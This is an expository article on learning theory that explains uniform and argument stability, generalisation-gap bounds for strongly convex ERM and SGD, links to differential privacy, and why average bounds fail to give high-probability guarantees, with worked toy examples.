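# Argument stability, uniform stability and high-probability generalisation bounds for learning algorithms

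## What does it mean for a learning algorithm to be stable, and why does stability help it generalise?

A learning algorithm takes a set of examples and returns a model. The algorithm is stable if replacing one of the examples changes the result only slightly. Stability is studied in statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics concerned with when a model that does well on its training data will also do well on new data. Roughly, if no single example has much influence on the model, the model's good score on a training example cannot be due to that example having been in the training set.

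In practice people check a model on held-out test data, and Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, acknowledge that this gives a very good estimate of its performance on new data. Stability theory is about what one can guarantee from the training sample alone.

### The learning set-up

A training sample S = (z₁, …, zₙ) consists of n examples, each an independent draw from one unknown distribution. An example might be a photograph with its label, or a patient's measurements with the outcome. A model is a list of d numbers, its parameters w, and d is the dimension of the problem. The loss ℓ(w, z) is the error of parameters w on example z, and it lies between 0 and some cap M. Two averages of the loss matter:

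Empirical risk: R̂(w) = (1/n) [ℓ(w, z₁) + … + ℓ(w, zₙ)]

Population risk: R(w) = E ℓ(w, z), the expected loss on a fresh example z

The algorithm A maps the sample S to parameters A(S). The generalisation gap, R(A(S)) − R̂(A(S)), is the loss on new data minus the training loss. The gap is random because the sample is random, so a guarantee can either bound the gap's average over all samples or bound the gap itself with confidence 1 − δ, meaning that the bound fails for a randomly drawn sample with probability at most δ.

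The running example from here on has n = 10,000 training examples, a loss between 0 and 1 (so M = 1), and δ = 0.01. With this δ, a bound may fail for up to 1% of randomly drawn training sets.

Many of the theorems also need to know how the loss behaves as the parameters move. Write ‖u − v‖ for the ordinary distance between two parameter vectors, and ∇ℓ for the gradient, the vector of slopes of the loss in each direction. Four conditions come up again and again, and Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, state them in their usual form:

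- The loss is L-Lipschitz if |ℓ(u, z) − ℓ(v, z)| ≤ L‖u − v‖. Moving the parameters a short way cannot change the loss by much.
- It is convex if its graph never dips below any of its tangents: ℓ(u, z) ≥ ℓ(v, z) + ⟨∇ℓ(v, z), u − v⟩. The angle brackets stand for the inner product.
- It is λ-strongly convex if the same inequality survives with (λ/2)‖u − v‖² added on the right, so that the graph curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount.
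- It is β-smooth if ‖∇ℓ(u, z) − ∇ℓ(v, z)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖, which rules out kinks.

The running example is a toy problem that meets all four conditions. Each data point z is a number between 0 and 1, w is a single guess in the same range, and the loss is ½(w − z)². The slope of the loss in w is w − z, which never exceeds 1 in size, so L = 1. The slope changes at a constant rate of 1, so β = λ = 1. The guess with the lowest empirical risk is the average of the training examples.

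### Why the usual inequality fails for learned parameters

Suppose somebody fixes w before looking at any data. Then ℓ(w, z₁), …, ℓ(w, zₙ) are independent random numbers between 0 and M, each with expected value R(w), and a standard concentration inequality due to Hoeffding applies. With confidence 1 − δ,

|R(w) − R̂(w)| ≤ M √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.016. No theory of learning can eliminate an error of this order. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, point out that it occurs even for an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same model.

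The argument breaks when the learned parameters A(S) replace w, because the same observations are used both to select the model and to score it. *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) starts from this problem. The n losses are no longer independent, because each depends on the whole sample through A(S). Their expected value is also no longer the population risk, because the i-th loss tests A(S) on zᵢ, which was also used to choose A(S).

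Empirical risk can be a completely misleading estimate of population risk. An algorithm that stores its training examples in a lookup table and answers wrongly on everything else has empirical risk 0 and population risk 1, however much data it has (assuming no example ever turns up twice). Selecting the best of many models can cause a milder version of the problem. If a million models guess yes or no by coin flip, each has a population risk of 0.5, but the one that scores best on 10,000 training examples will have an empirical risk of about 0.476. This gap of 0.024 is well above the 0.016 that Hoeffding's inequality allows for a model fixed in advance.

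### Uniform stability

Call two samples of the same size neighbouring if they differ in exactly one example. An algorithm A has uniform stability γ if, for every pair of neighbouring samples S and S′ and every example z,

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ γ.

The notion comes from Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*. They worked with the removal of an example rather than its replacement. The two versions differ by a factor of at most two, since replacing an example amounts to removing the old one and then putting in the new one, and each step costs at most the removal constant. Most later papers define γ by replacement, as above. (A close relative, uniform argument stability, measures how far the parameters move instead of how much the loss changes.)

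In the toy problem, replacing one number between 0 and 1 with another moves the average by at most 1/n. The loss is 1-Lipschitz, so it also changes by at most 1/n, and γ is at most 0.0001 when n = 10,000. The lookup table is at the other extreme, with γ = 1, because removing an example from its training sample raises the loss on that example from 0 to 1.

This definition is strict because it takes the worst case over all samples and all test examples, including ones that the distribution would practically never produce. Taking the worst case lets one establish γ by analysing the algorithm and the loss, without knowing anything about the data. But if a deterministic classifier's loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the change in loss is always 0 or 1, so γ can only be 0 or 1, and an algorithm with γ = 0 has learned nothing from its sample. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoided this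 problem by analysing classifiers that output a real number, with the sign as the predicted label, and using a loss that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the number approaches the wrong sign.

### Stability bounds the average gap

Uniform stability γ implies that the expected generalisation gap is at most γ in absolute value. The proof takes a few lines. Bousquet and Elisseeff state the key identity as a lemma, and Hardt and colleagues give a version that also covers randomised algorithms.

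Let S = (z₁, …, zₙ) be the sample and z′ a freshly drawn example. Let Sⁱ be S with zᵢ replaced by z′.

1. Since z′ plays no part in training A(S), the expected population risk is E ℓ(A(S), z′).
2. The expected training loss on the i-th example is E ℓ(A(S), zᵢ). Both zᵢ and z′ are independent draws from the same distribution, so exchanging their names leaves every expected value as it was. After the exchange, S has become Sⁱ and zᵢ has become z′, and therefore E ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) = E ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z′).
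3. Subtract, and average over i:

E[R(A(S)) − R̂(A(S))] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z′)].

S and Sⁱ are neighbouring samples, so every difference on the right lies between −γ and γ. Their average therefore does too, which completes the proof.

Line 3 is an equality. Its right-hand side compares the loss on the same example z′ under a model that was not trained on it and a model that was, so the expected generalisation gap is exactly the average reduction in loss that an example gets from being in the training sample. The argument uses uniform stability only in the last step, to bound this reduction. It does not use convexity, smoothness or the dimension d.

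In the toy problem, the expected gap is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the examples. For n = 10,000 this is at most 0.000025, while the stability bound is 0.0001, so the bound is loose by a factor of at least four but has the right dependence on n. In the running example with γ = 0.01, if the training loss averages 0.20 over many samples, the population risk averages at most 0.21. Whether something similar holds for the one sample a practitioner has is a separate and harder question.

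### What stability costs

The goal is low excess risk, which is the population risk of A(S) minus the lowest population risk attainable in the allowed set. This requires a low training loss as well as a small gap. An algorithm that always returns the same parameters has γ = 0 and no gap on average, but it learns nothing from the data.

Regularisation is the standard way to trade training error against stability. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the parameters w with the lowest average training loss. When the losses are 1-Lipschitz and λ-strongly convex, ERM has uniform stability 4/(λn), a bound that Feldman and Vondrák take from the 2002 paper. When the losses lack curvature, adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training objective supplies it. With n = 10,000 and λ = 0.04, the formula gives γ = 0.01, the value in the running example. If the parameters lie within distance 1 of the origin,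 the penalty changes the objective by at most λ/2 = 0.02.

Cutting λ to 0.004 makes the penalty negligible but raises γ to 0.1. Raising λ to 0.4 lowers γ to 0.001, but the penalty can then distort the objective by as much as 0.2. The best compromise sets λ to order 1/√n, which makes γ the same order. Feldman and Vondrák note that the same compromise applies to gradient descent on smooth convex losses, with the sum of the step sizes in place of 1/λ. So γ = 0.01 at n = 10,000 is about what results from tuning an algorithm for the lowest expected loss.

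### The older route, and why it pays for dimension

Before stability, the usual way to handle the dependence between model and data was uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between empirical and population risk for every model at once. If the two risks are within ε of each other for all w in the allowed set, it does not matter how the algorithm picked its w. Bousquet and Elisseeff compare the two approaches: uniform convergence bounds the probability of a large gap anywhere in the class, including at models the algorithm would never return, while stability analysis bounds it only at the algorithm's own output.

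Requiring the bound to hold for every model in a finite class loosens it only modestly. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each of N models with failure probability δ/N replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2N/δ), which for a million models raises the bound in the running example from 0.016 to 0.031. A class with d real parameters is infinite, but if the loss is Lipschitz, nearby parameters have nearly equal losses, so it is enough to check a grid that comes within ε of every point in the unit ball. Such a grid has about (1/ε)ᵈ points. The logarithm of that number is proportional to d, so the bound on the gap is of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors.

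*Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) shows with a fairly simple construction that convexity does not remove the dependence on the dimension d. In d dimensions there are at least 2^(d/6) unit vectors, no two of them close to parallel. Let each example be a random subset of these vectors, each included by a fair coin flip. The loss of w on an example is the larger of ½ and the greatest inner product of w with a vector in the subset. This loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz. If w is one of the vectors, its loss is 1 when the subset contains it and ½ otherwise, so its population risk is ¾. Its empirical risk depends on n coin flips, and among 2^(d/6) such sequences of flips, some will have a fraction of heads that differs from ½ by order √(d/n).

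ERM can also fail on this construction. If n is at most d/6, then more often than not some vector appears in none of the subsets. Its empirical risk is ½, the lowest possible, but its population risk is still ¾. The zero vector has the same empirical risk and a population risk of ½, so ERM fails here only if it chooses the wrong minimiser. In other problems there is no better minimiser to choose. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, built a convex problem with d = 6n in which, with probability at least one half, the minimiser is unique and its excess risk stays above a constant however large n is. Regularised ERM and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters using one randomly chosen example at a time, still learn this problem from a number of examples that does not depend on d.

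*Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables* (Cheng, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) collects the current sample sizes for convex 1-Lipschitz losses. The table lists them for parameters in the unit ball, without constant factors. The last column uses accuracy ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and d = 10,000.

| Guarantee | Examples needed, up to constants | Order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
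| Gap at most ε for every model at once | (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε² | 1,000,000 |
| Excess risk at most ε for ERM | d/ε + ln(1/δ)/ε² | 100,000 |
| Excess risk at most ε for the best algorithm, such as SGD | ln(1/δ)/ε² | 500 |

These are worst cases. The result in the ERM row is fairly recent. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023) proved in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that d/ε examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the grid argument gives d/ε². Uniform convergence works well enough with few parameters and plenty of data. But when d = n, √(d/n) equals 1, which is uninformative for a loss between 0 and 1, while 4/(λn) does not depend on d.

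Early work on stability studied the nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a new point by a vote among the closest training examples. Its class of possible classifiers is too rich for any bound based on the size of the class to be useful. By Bousquet and Elisseeff's account, Rogers and Wagner (1978) obtained the first quantitative result, bounding the variance of the leave-one-out error by how much the learned function changes when one training point is removed. Devroye and Wagner (1979) extended this to other local rules, and Kearns and Ron (1999) named the notion hypothesis stability. Bousquet and colleagues trace the underlying idea to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974. These early notions mostly measured stability on average, and they led mostly to bounds on variances. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) replaced the average with a worst case, which was strong enough to give bounds at confidence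 1 − δ for a family of regularised methods, including support vector machines and regularised least squares.

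## What is argument stability, and how does it differ from uniform stability?

Uniform stability compares the losses of two models trained on neighbouring samples. Uniform argument stability compares the models themselves, by the distance between their parameters. (The parameters are an argument of the loss function, hence the name.) An algorithm A has uniform argument stability α if, for every pair of neighbouring samples S and S′,

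‖A(S) − A(S′)‖ ≤ α.

In the toy problem α is exactly 1/n, the distance that the average moves when one example changes from 0 to 1.

Bousquet and Elisseeff's proofs already used this distance as an intermediate step. Liu, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) named it and studied it in its own right in *Algorithmic Stability and Hypothesis Complexity*. They considered linear prediction, where a model h predicts the number ⟨h, x⟩ from an input x, and measured the distance between two models in a norm on the space of such functions. The space may have infinitely many dimensions, and the norm need not be Euclidean.

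### Randomised algorithms

SGD's output depends on a random seed as well as on the sample. In *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020) therefore treat the distance ‖A(S) − A(S′)‖ as a random variable. Both runs use the same seed, so SGD visits the same positions in the two samples in the same order, and any difference between the outputs comes from the replaced example.

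A bound on this random distance can hold on average over the seeds, for all but a fraction θ of them, or for every seed. An average distance of 0.01 could mean 0.01 for every seed, or 1 for one seed in a hundred and 0 for the rest. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Optimization with Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Problems* (Lei, 2022) defines argument stability by the average distance, which is enough to bound the average generalisation gap. Bassily and colleagues prove upper bounds of the stronger kinds because they also want guarantees for individual runs.

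The two definitions compare as follows.

| | Uniform stability γ | Uniform argument stability α |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | the loss on a test example | the learned parameters |
| Worst case over | neighbouring samples and all test examples | neighbouring samples only |
| Depends on the loss used for evaluation | yes | no |
| Depends on the norm | no | yes |
| Depends on how the parameters describe the model | no | yes |

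### From parameters to loss

If the loss is L-Lipschitz, argument stability α implies uniform stability of at most Lα. For any test example z,

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ L‖A(S) − A(S′)‖ ≤ Lα.

The first inequality holds because the loss is L-Lipschitz, and the second follows from the definition of α. The right-hand side does not depend on z, so the bound holds for every test example. In the running example L = 1, so α = 0.01 gives γ ≤ 0.01, and the average generalisation gap is therefore at most 0.01.

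Liu and colleagues assume the loss is L-Lipschitz in the prediction ⟨h, x⟩ rather than in the parameters h. If the inputs have norm at most B, this gives γ ≤ LBα.

Only the product Lα matters for generalisation. If we multiply all the parameters by 10 and adjust the model to make the same predictions, α becomes ten times larger and L ten times smaller, so Lα stays the same.

### The converse fails

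Liu and colleagues note that uniform stability need not imply argument stability. A small change to the toy problem gives an example. Let the parameters be a pair (w₁, w₂), both between 0 and 1, and let the loss be ½(w₁ − z)², which does not depend on w₂. The loss is still convex, smooth and 1-Lipschitz. The algorithm sets w₁ to the average of the training examples, and sets w₂ to 1 if an odd number of them exceed ½ and to 0 otherwise.

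With n = 10,000, replacing one training example, 0.4, with 0.6 changes w₁ by 0.00002 but changes w₂ by 1. The algorithm has uniform stability γ ≤ 0.0001 but argument stability α ≥ 1. It generalises exactly as well as the original algorithm, and it is also an ERM because every value of w₂ gives the same training loss.

Neural networks with different weights can compute the same function. A ReLU neuron takes a weighted sum ⟨u, x⟩ of its inputs, replaces a negative result with 0, and multiplies by an output weight v, giving v · max(0, ⟨u, x⟩). Multiplying u by a positive constant c and dividing v by c leaves the output unchanged for every x. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) uses this neuron as the simplest case of a symmetry that holds in much larger networks. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021)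 notes that scaling one layer by c and a later one by 1/c can likewise change the Euclidean norm of the weights arbitrarily without changing the function the network computes.

For a neuron with a single input, the weights (u, v) = (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) describe the same function but are about 99 apart. An algorithm that switched from one to the other when a training example changed would have γ = 0 and a huge α. Parameter distance can also understate the difference between two functions. The weights (100, 0.01) and (100, 0.02) are only 0.01 apart, yet the second neuron's output is twice the first's. The bound γ ≤ Lα still holds, because u = 100 magnifies any change in v a hundredfold, which makes L large in that region. A small α is therefore of little use for a network unless something also keeps its weights from growing.

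One solution is to measure the distance between the functions. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) does this at each step of training, using the same seed for both samples, and assumes that the loss is Lipschitz in that distance. The problem hardly arises for the linear predictors of Liu and colleagues, because their norm is already a norm on functions.

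### Why strongly convex ERM is argument stable

The main positive example is ERM with a strongly convex objective. Let

F_S(w) = R̂_S(w) + r(w),

where R̂_S is the empirical risk on S and r is an optional penalty such as (λ/2)‖w‖². Suppose that F_S is λ-strongly convex for every sample and that the loss ℓ is L-Lipschitz. Let S and S′ be neighbouring samples, with zᵢ in S where S′ has z′. Write w for the minimiser of F_S, w′ for the minimiser of F_S′, and D = ‖w − w′‖.

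1. Strong convexity says that F_S lies above its tangent at w by at least (λ/2) times the squared distance. At a minimum the tangent does not slope downwards in any allowed direction, so F_S(w′) − F_S(w) ≥ (λ/2)D². The same argument for the other sample gives F_S′(w) − F_S′(w′) ≥ (λ/2)D².
2. Add the two inequalities. The penalty and the n − 1 shared examples cancel, leaving only the replaced example:

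   λD² ≤ (1/n) ( [ℓ(w′, zᵢ) − ℓ(w, zᵢ)] + [ℓ(w, z′) − ℓ(w′, z′)] ).
3. Each square bracket is at most LD, because the loss is L-Lipschitz. So λD² ≤ 2LD/n, and dividing by λD gives

   D ≤ 2L/(λn).

The samples were arbitrary, so α ≤ 2L/(λn), a bound that does not depend on the dimension d. With L = 1, λ = 0.02 and n = 10,000, the bound is 2/200 = 0.01, the value in the running example.

The constant 2 is the best possible. Take the loss zw, where w is a single number and z is either 1 or −1, with the penalty (λ/2)w². The minimiser is −1/λ times the average of the examples. Flipping the sign of one example moves the average by 2/n, so it moves the minimiser by exactly 2/(λn).

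Step 2 also gives a partial converse. If the algorithm has uniform stability γ, each square bracket is at most γ, so D ≤ √(2γ/(λn)). For γ = 0.01 and the same λ and n, this bound is again 0.01. The two notions are therefore nearly interchangeable for strongly convex ERM. This does not apply to the counterexample with w₂, because its training objective has no curvature in the direction of w₂.

### Different constants in different sources

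Feldman and Vondrák's formula 4/(λn) is twice the 2/(λn) that the proof above gives for γ when L = 1, which is why λ was 0.04 earlier and is 0.02 here. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* also has a 4, because its proof applies strong convexity to only one of the two objectives and so has (λ/2)D² on the left instead of λD². The lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) have the smaller constant, 2. Some of the remaining differences are only notation. For example, a penalty written as λ‖w‖² has curvature 2λ, so λ then stands for twice as much regularisation.

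Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, derive the bound 2/(λn) differently, for differentiable losses with slope at most 1. They show that the distance between the minimisers of two λ-strongly convex functions is at most 1/λ times the largest gradient norm of the functions' difference. This bound can be sharper than 2L/(λn). In the toy problem, λ = 1 and the objectives for two neighbouring samples differ by a function with slope (zᵢ − z′)/n, which is at most 1/n in size. The bound is therefore α ≤ 1/n, which is exact and half of 2L/(λn).

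A larger discrepancy arises when a solver stops early. *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (2021) shows that if the solver stops within Δ of the objective's minimum, the parameters lie within √(2Δ/λ) of the exact minimiser. Uniform stability compares the results on two samples, so the two errors together add √(8L²Δ/λ) to it. With λ = 0.02 and L = 1, keeping this term to 0.01 requires Δ = 0.00000025.

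Feldman and Vondrák's remark that minimising to within 1/n is enough to preserve the stability bound up to a constant factor cannot be true of every solver. In the example with loss zw, suppose that the solver lands 0.1 to the left or right of the minimiser, depending on whether the sample contains an odd or even number of 1s. Its objective value is within 0.0001 = 1/n of the minimum, but flipping one example can move the parameter by about 0.2. A solver whose errors vary smoothly with the data would do much better, but proving that they do requires an analysis of the solver.

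### What the stronger condition gives

γ measures stability for one loss function, while α gives a bound for every Lipschitz loss. People often train a classifier on a smooth loss and then evaluate it with a different one, such as the gradually rising loss that Bousquet and Elisseeff used. If the second loss is 5-Lipschitz in the parameters, α = 0.01 gives γ ≤ 0.05 for it, with no new analysis of the training. In the counterexample above, switching to the loss |w₂ − z| would raise γ from 0.0001 to 1.

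For a fixed algorithm, the largest uniform stability constant over all 1-Lipschitz losses is exactly α. It is at most α by the inequality γ ≤ Lα with L = 1. It reaches α because, for any neighbouring samples S and S′, the loss ‖w − A(S′)‖ is 1-Lipschitz and its values at A(S) and A(S′) differ by the full distance between these two outputs.

Argument stability also carries over to gradients. If the loss is β-smooth, then ‖∇ℓ(A(S), z) − ∇ℓ(A(S′), z)‖ ≤ βα for every z. This is useful when the loss is not convex, because training can then only be expected to find a point where the gradient of the empirical risk is small. Lei calls an algorithm ε-uniformly stable in gradients if, for every test example, the mean squared change of the gradient over the seeds is at most ε². His theorem bounds the expected difference between the gradients of the population and empirical risk by

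4ε + √(V/n),

where V is the variance of the gradient over fresh examples. (For a randomised algorithm, a bound on the average parameter distance is not quite enough here, since the definition uses the mean square.) With β = 1, α = 0.01 and gradients no longer than 1, this comes to 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. If a deterministic training method reaches a point where the empirical gradient is zero, the population gradient there has expected length at most 0.05.

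When the loss is non-convex and has kinks, its gradient may not exist, so Lei smooths the two risks before comparing them. The smoothed version of a function F is its Moreau envelope, whose value at w is the minimum over v of F(v) + ρ‖w − v‖². Here ρ measures how far F is from convex, in that adding (ρ/2)‖w‖² to F makes it convex. For an L-Lipschitz loss with argument stability α, the gradients of the two envelopes differ on average by at most 4L/√n + √(32Lαρ). The square root makes this bound much weaker. With L = ρ = 1 and the running values, the bound is 0.04 + 0.57 = 0.61, which is of little use because the gradients themselves have length at most 1.

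Liu and colleagues also wanted to use argument stability for a high-probability bound that exploits how the learned parameters cluster around their average.

### Noise and differential privacy

The distance α has a second life in privacy research. Differential privacy, a definition due to Dwork and colleagues, limits how much one person's record can influence what an algorithm releases. Chaudhuri and colleagues state it for learning. A randomised algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring samples and every set O of possible results,

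P(A(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε P(A(S′) ∈ O).

For small ε, the factor e^ε is about 1 + ε, so someone who sees the released model and knows every record except one can learn little about the missing record.

Ordinary ERM does not satisfy this for any ε. It is deterministic, so if two neighbouring samples give different minimisers, a result that is certain under one sample is impossible under the other. The remedy that Chaudhuri and colleagues adapt from Dwork's group is to add a random vector b to the minimiser, with probability density proportional to exp(−ε‖b‖/α). Suppose the released vector is f. It came from noise f − w if the sample was S, and from noise f − w′ if the sample was S′. The ratio of the two densities is

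exp( (ε/α) (‖f − w′‖ − ‖f − w‖) ) ≤ exp( (ε/α) ‖w − w′‖ ) ≤ e^ε,

by the triangle inequality and the definition of α. This holds for every f, so the released model is ε-differentially private.

Privacy papers usually call α the L₂-sensitivity. *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (2021) defines the sensitivity of an objective as the largest distance between its minimisers on two datasets that differ in one record. This is the uniform argument stability of ERM.

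Uniform stability cannot replace α in this argument. In the counterexample γ is 0.0001, but anyone who knows 9,999 of the numbers and sees w₂ can tell whether the last number exceeds ½. An average over seeds is not enough either, because if one seed in a hundred moves the parameters by 1, noise on the scale of 0.01 does not hide that change. *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics* (2016) applies the method to SGD by bounding the distance for the model that SGD returns and adding noise only at the end, so the training code does not need to change.

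Conversely, differential privacy implies uniform stability. If an algorithm is ε-differentially private and the loss lies between 0 and 1, its average loss over its own randomness on any test example changes by at most e^ε − 1 when one training example changes. So ε = 0.01 gives uniform stability of about 0.01 in expectation.

The noise reduces accuracy more as the number of parameters grows. In d dimensions its average length is dα/ε. With α = 0.01 and ε = 1, this is 0.1 for 10 parameters and 1 for 100 parameters, which equals the radius of the unit ball. Chaudhuri and colleagues also tried adding a random linear term to the objective before minimising it. In their experiments on demographic and benchmark data, this generally gave better classifiers than adding noise afterwards, though their proof requires a smoother loss.

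### What it costs

An algorithm has a small α only if changing one training example barely moves its parameters in any direction, including directions that do not affect any prediction. Strong convexity ensures this, but many useful models lack it. Some algorithms have no parameter vector. The nearest-neighbour rule, for example, stores its sample, so defining α for it would first require choosing a distance between classifiers.

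Where parameters exist, the value of α depends on the norm. If each of 10,000 parameters moves by 0.0001, the Euclidean distance is 0.01 but the sum of the absolute changes is 1. The Lipschitz constant L also depends on the norm. When distance is the sum of absolute changes, L is the largest absolute entry of the gradient instead of its Euclidean length. If the gradient has 10,000 entries of 0.01 each, its Euclidean length is 1 and its largest entry is 0.01, so Lα is 0.01 in both norms. If the gradient is concentrated on a few parameters, the Euclidean norm gives the smaller bound for the same parameter changes.

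The choice of norm also affects how quickly α falls as n grows, because a penalty suited to another norm may curve less sharply around its minimum. *Black-Box Uniform Stability for Non-Euclidean Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) covers objectives that rise from their minimum like the ν-th power of the distance, with a constant μ in the role of λ. The exact minimisers for neighbouring samples are then at most (2νL/(nμ))^(1/(ν−1)) apart. For ν = 2 this bound is the familiar 4L/(μn), which is 0.02 when L = 1, μ = 0.02 and n = 10,000. For ν = 3 the bound is 0.17 with the same values, and it falls only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples instead of twice as many.

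## Why does a bound on the average gap not cover a single training run?

An algorithm with uniform stability 0.01 has a generalisation gap of at most 0.01 on average over samples. But a practitioner has only one sample, and this bound alone would allow a gap of 1 on one sample in a hundred. A bound on the average over seeds has the same limitation.

### What the probability refers to

A theorem about a learning algorithm can hold "with high probability" over the training sample, over the algorithm's random seed, or under a stability condition that holds only for most samples. These meanings are distinct, and papers often combine them.

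The confidence 1 − δ concerns the draw of the training sample, and it matters most when people use one sample many times. Feldman and Vondrák give the example of tuning, where a practitioner trains a model under several settings and keeps the one with the lowest training error. With 100 settings, δ/100 replaces δ, as it does for any finite class of 100 models. This makes a bound that grows like 1/δ 100 times larger, whereas for δ = 0.01 a bound that grows like ln(1/δ) only doubles, because the logarithm rises from 4.6 to 9.2. An optimiser that stops when the training loss reaches a target raises the same problem, because it checks that loss repeatedly.

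A randomised algorithm such as SGD can also go wrong on an ordinary sample because of an unlucky seed, with probability θ. This matters to anyone who can afford only one large training run and will deploy the resulting model. A theorem can hold with high probability over the sample but still average over the seed. For example, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen bound the root mean square of the gap over the seeds, with high probability over the sample.

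Replacing one training example may have a small effect for all but a fraction p of samples. A classifier that outputs hard labels has a uniform stability of 0 or 1, so a stability theorem is useful for it only if the theorem allows some exceptional samples. The stability assumption can then fail with probability p and the generalisation bound with probability δ, and p usually has to be much smaller than δ.

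### Markov's inequality and its price

By Markov's inequality, a random quantity that is never negative and has mean m exceeds m/δ with probability at most δ. Feldman and Vondrák point out that the gap can be negative, so the inequality does not apply. An average gap of 0.01 therefore does not imply a gap of at most 0.1 on 90% of samples.

An artificial example shows the problem. Suppose the correct answer to every question is "no", no question occurs twice, and each example carries a whole number between 1 and 50, all equally likely. The algorithm stores its training questions and adds up their numbers. If the total is even, it answers "no" to the stored questions and "yes" to all others, so its training loss is 0 and its population risk is 1. If the total is odd, it swaps the two answers, so its training loss is 1 and its population risk is 0. The gap is 1 on half of the samples and −1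 on the other half, so it averages 0.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) cannot behave like this, because it always chooses a model with the lowest training loss. According to Feldman and Vondrák, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2010) showed that ERM's average absolute gap is of order γ + 1/√n. Markov's inequality applies to the absolute gap because it is never negative. In the running example, this gives 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, ignoring constants. Dividing by δ = 0.01 gives a bound of 2, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1.

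Excess risk is never negative, so Markov's inequality always applies to it, but a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ is still 1/δ times the mean. In the toy problem, the excess risk is half the squared distance from the average of the training examples to the true mean. The average of 10,000 examples is close to normally distributed, so the excess risk exceeds 6.6 times its mean on only 1% of samples, while Markov's inequality allows for 100 times the mean. At δ = 0.0001, the true factor is about 15 and Markov's is 10,000.

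Applying the inequality to a high power of the gap does much better. Suppose that (E|gap|^q)^(1/q) ≤ aq for some constant a and every q ≥ 2. Then

P(|gap| ≥ e·aq) ≤ E|gap|^q / (e·aq)^q ≤ e^(−q).

Setting q = ln(1/δ) gives |gap| ≤ e·a·ln(1/δ) with confidence 1 − δ. For δ = 0.01, the factor in front of a is 12.5 instead of 100. Uniform stability gives a factor of ln(1/δ) because it controls every power of the gap, and *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) showed that uniform stability alone cannot give anything better. Averages of the instability do not control the high powers of the gap.

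### An algorithm that memorises rarely

Under a modified rule, the algorithm answers "no" to every question unless its numbers add up to a multiple of 50, which happens with probability p = 1/50 = 0.02. In that case, it answers "no" to the stored questions and "yes" to all others.

The algorithm memorises on 2% of samples, where its gap is 1, and has a gap of 0 on the rest, so its average gap is 0.02. Its average instability is also small. Replacing one example changes the loss on a fresh question only if exactly one of the two samples triggers memorisation, which has probability 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.039. But on the 2% of samples that trigger memorisation, the model gets every new question wrong, so no bound below 1 can hold at 99% confidence.

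The training loss is 0 on every sample, so this algorithm is an ERM and Markov's inequality applies. The inequality is exact here at a threshold of 1, because the probability of a gap of 1 equals the average gap. So no theorem that assumes only a small average gap can replace 1/δ with ln(1/δ). It is also impossible to tell a good model from a bad one by the training loss alone.

Tuning makes a large gap more likely. Suppose that each of 100 settings memorises the training sample with probability 2%, independently of the others, and otherwise has a training loss of 0.2. Then at least one setting memorises with probability 87%, and choosing the lowest training loss selects a setting that does.

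The problem shows up in the uniform stability parameter γ, which equals 1 however small p is. On a sample that triggers memorisation, replacing one example with another that carries the same number raises the loss on the removed question from 0 to 1, as with the lookup table.

### Stability on average

The weaker notions of stability differ in which example they test the model on and in what they average. Most of them compare A(S) with A(S∖i), the model trained without the i-th example. *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for Lq Stable Learning Rules* (Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári, 2019) presents several of them together. The table gives their values for the algorithm that memorises on 2% of samples. Every average is over the samples and, where there is one, the fresh example z.

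| Notion | Quantity that must be small | Value when p = 0.02 | Bound for one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error stability | change in the average loss on a fresh example | 0 | none on the gap |
| On-average stability | average signed change in loss on zᵢ when a fresh example replaces it | 0.02 | none, only the average gap |
| Hypothesis stability | average absolute change in loss on a fresh example | 0.039 | order √(1/δ), for the leave-one-out estimate |
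| Pointwise hypothesis stability | average absolute change in loss on zᵢ itself | 0.02 | order √(1/δ) |
| Uniform stability | largest change in loss for any sample and any example | 1 | order ln(1/δ) |

On-average stability equals the expected gap, by the exchange argument that proves the average bound. The algorithm whose gap is 1 or −1 therefore has an on-average stability of 0. *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond* (2022) uses a version for parameters. It averages the distance between the parameters learned from the full sample and those learned from each sample with one example replaced, and uses this average to bound the expected gap of gradient methods.

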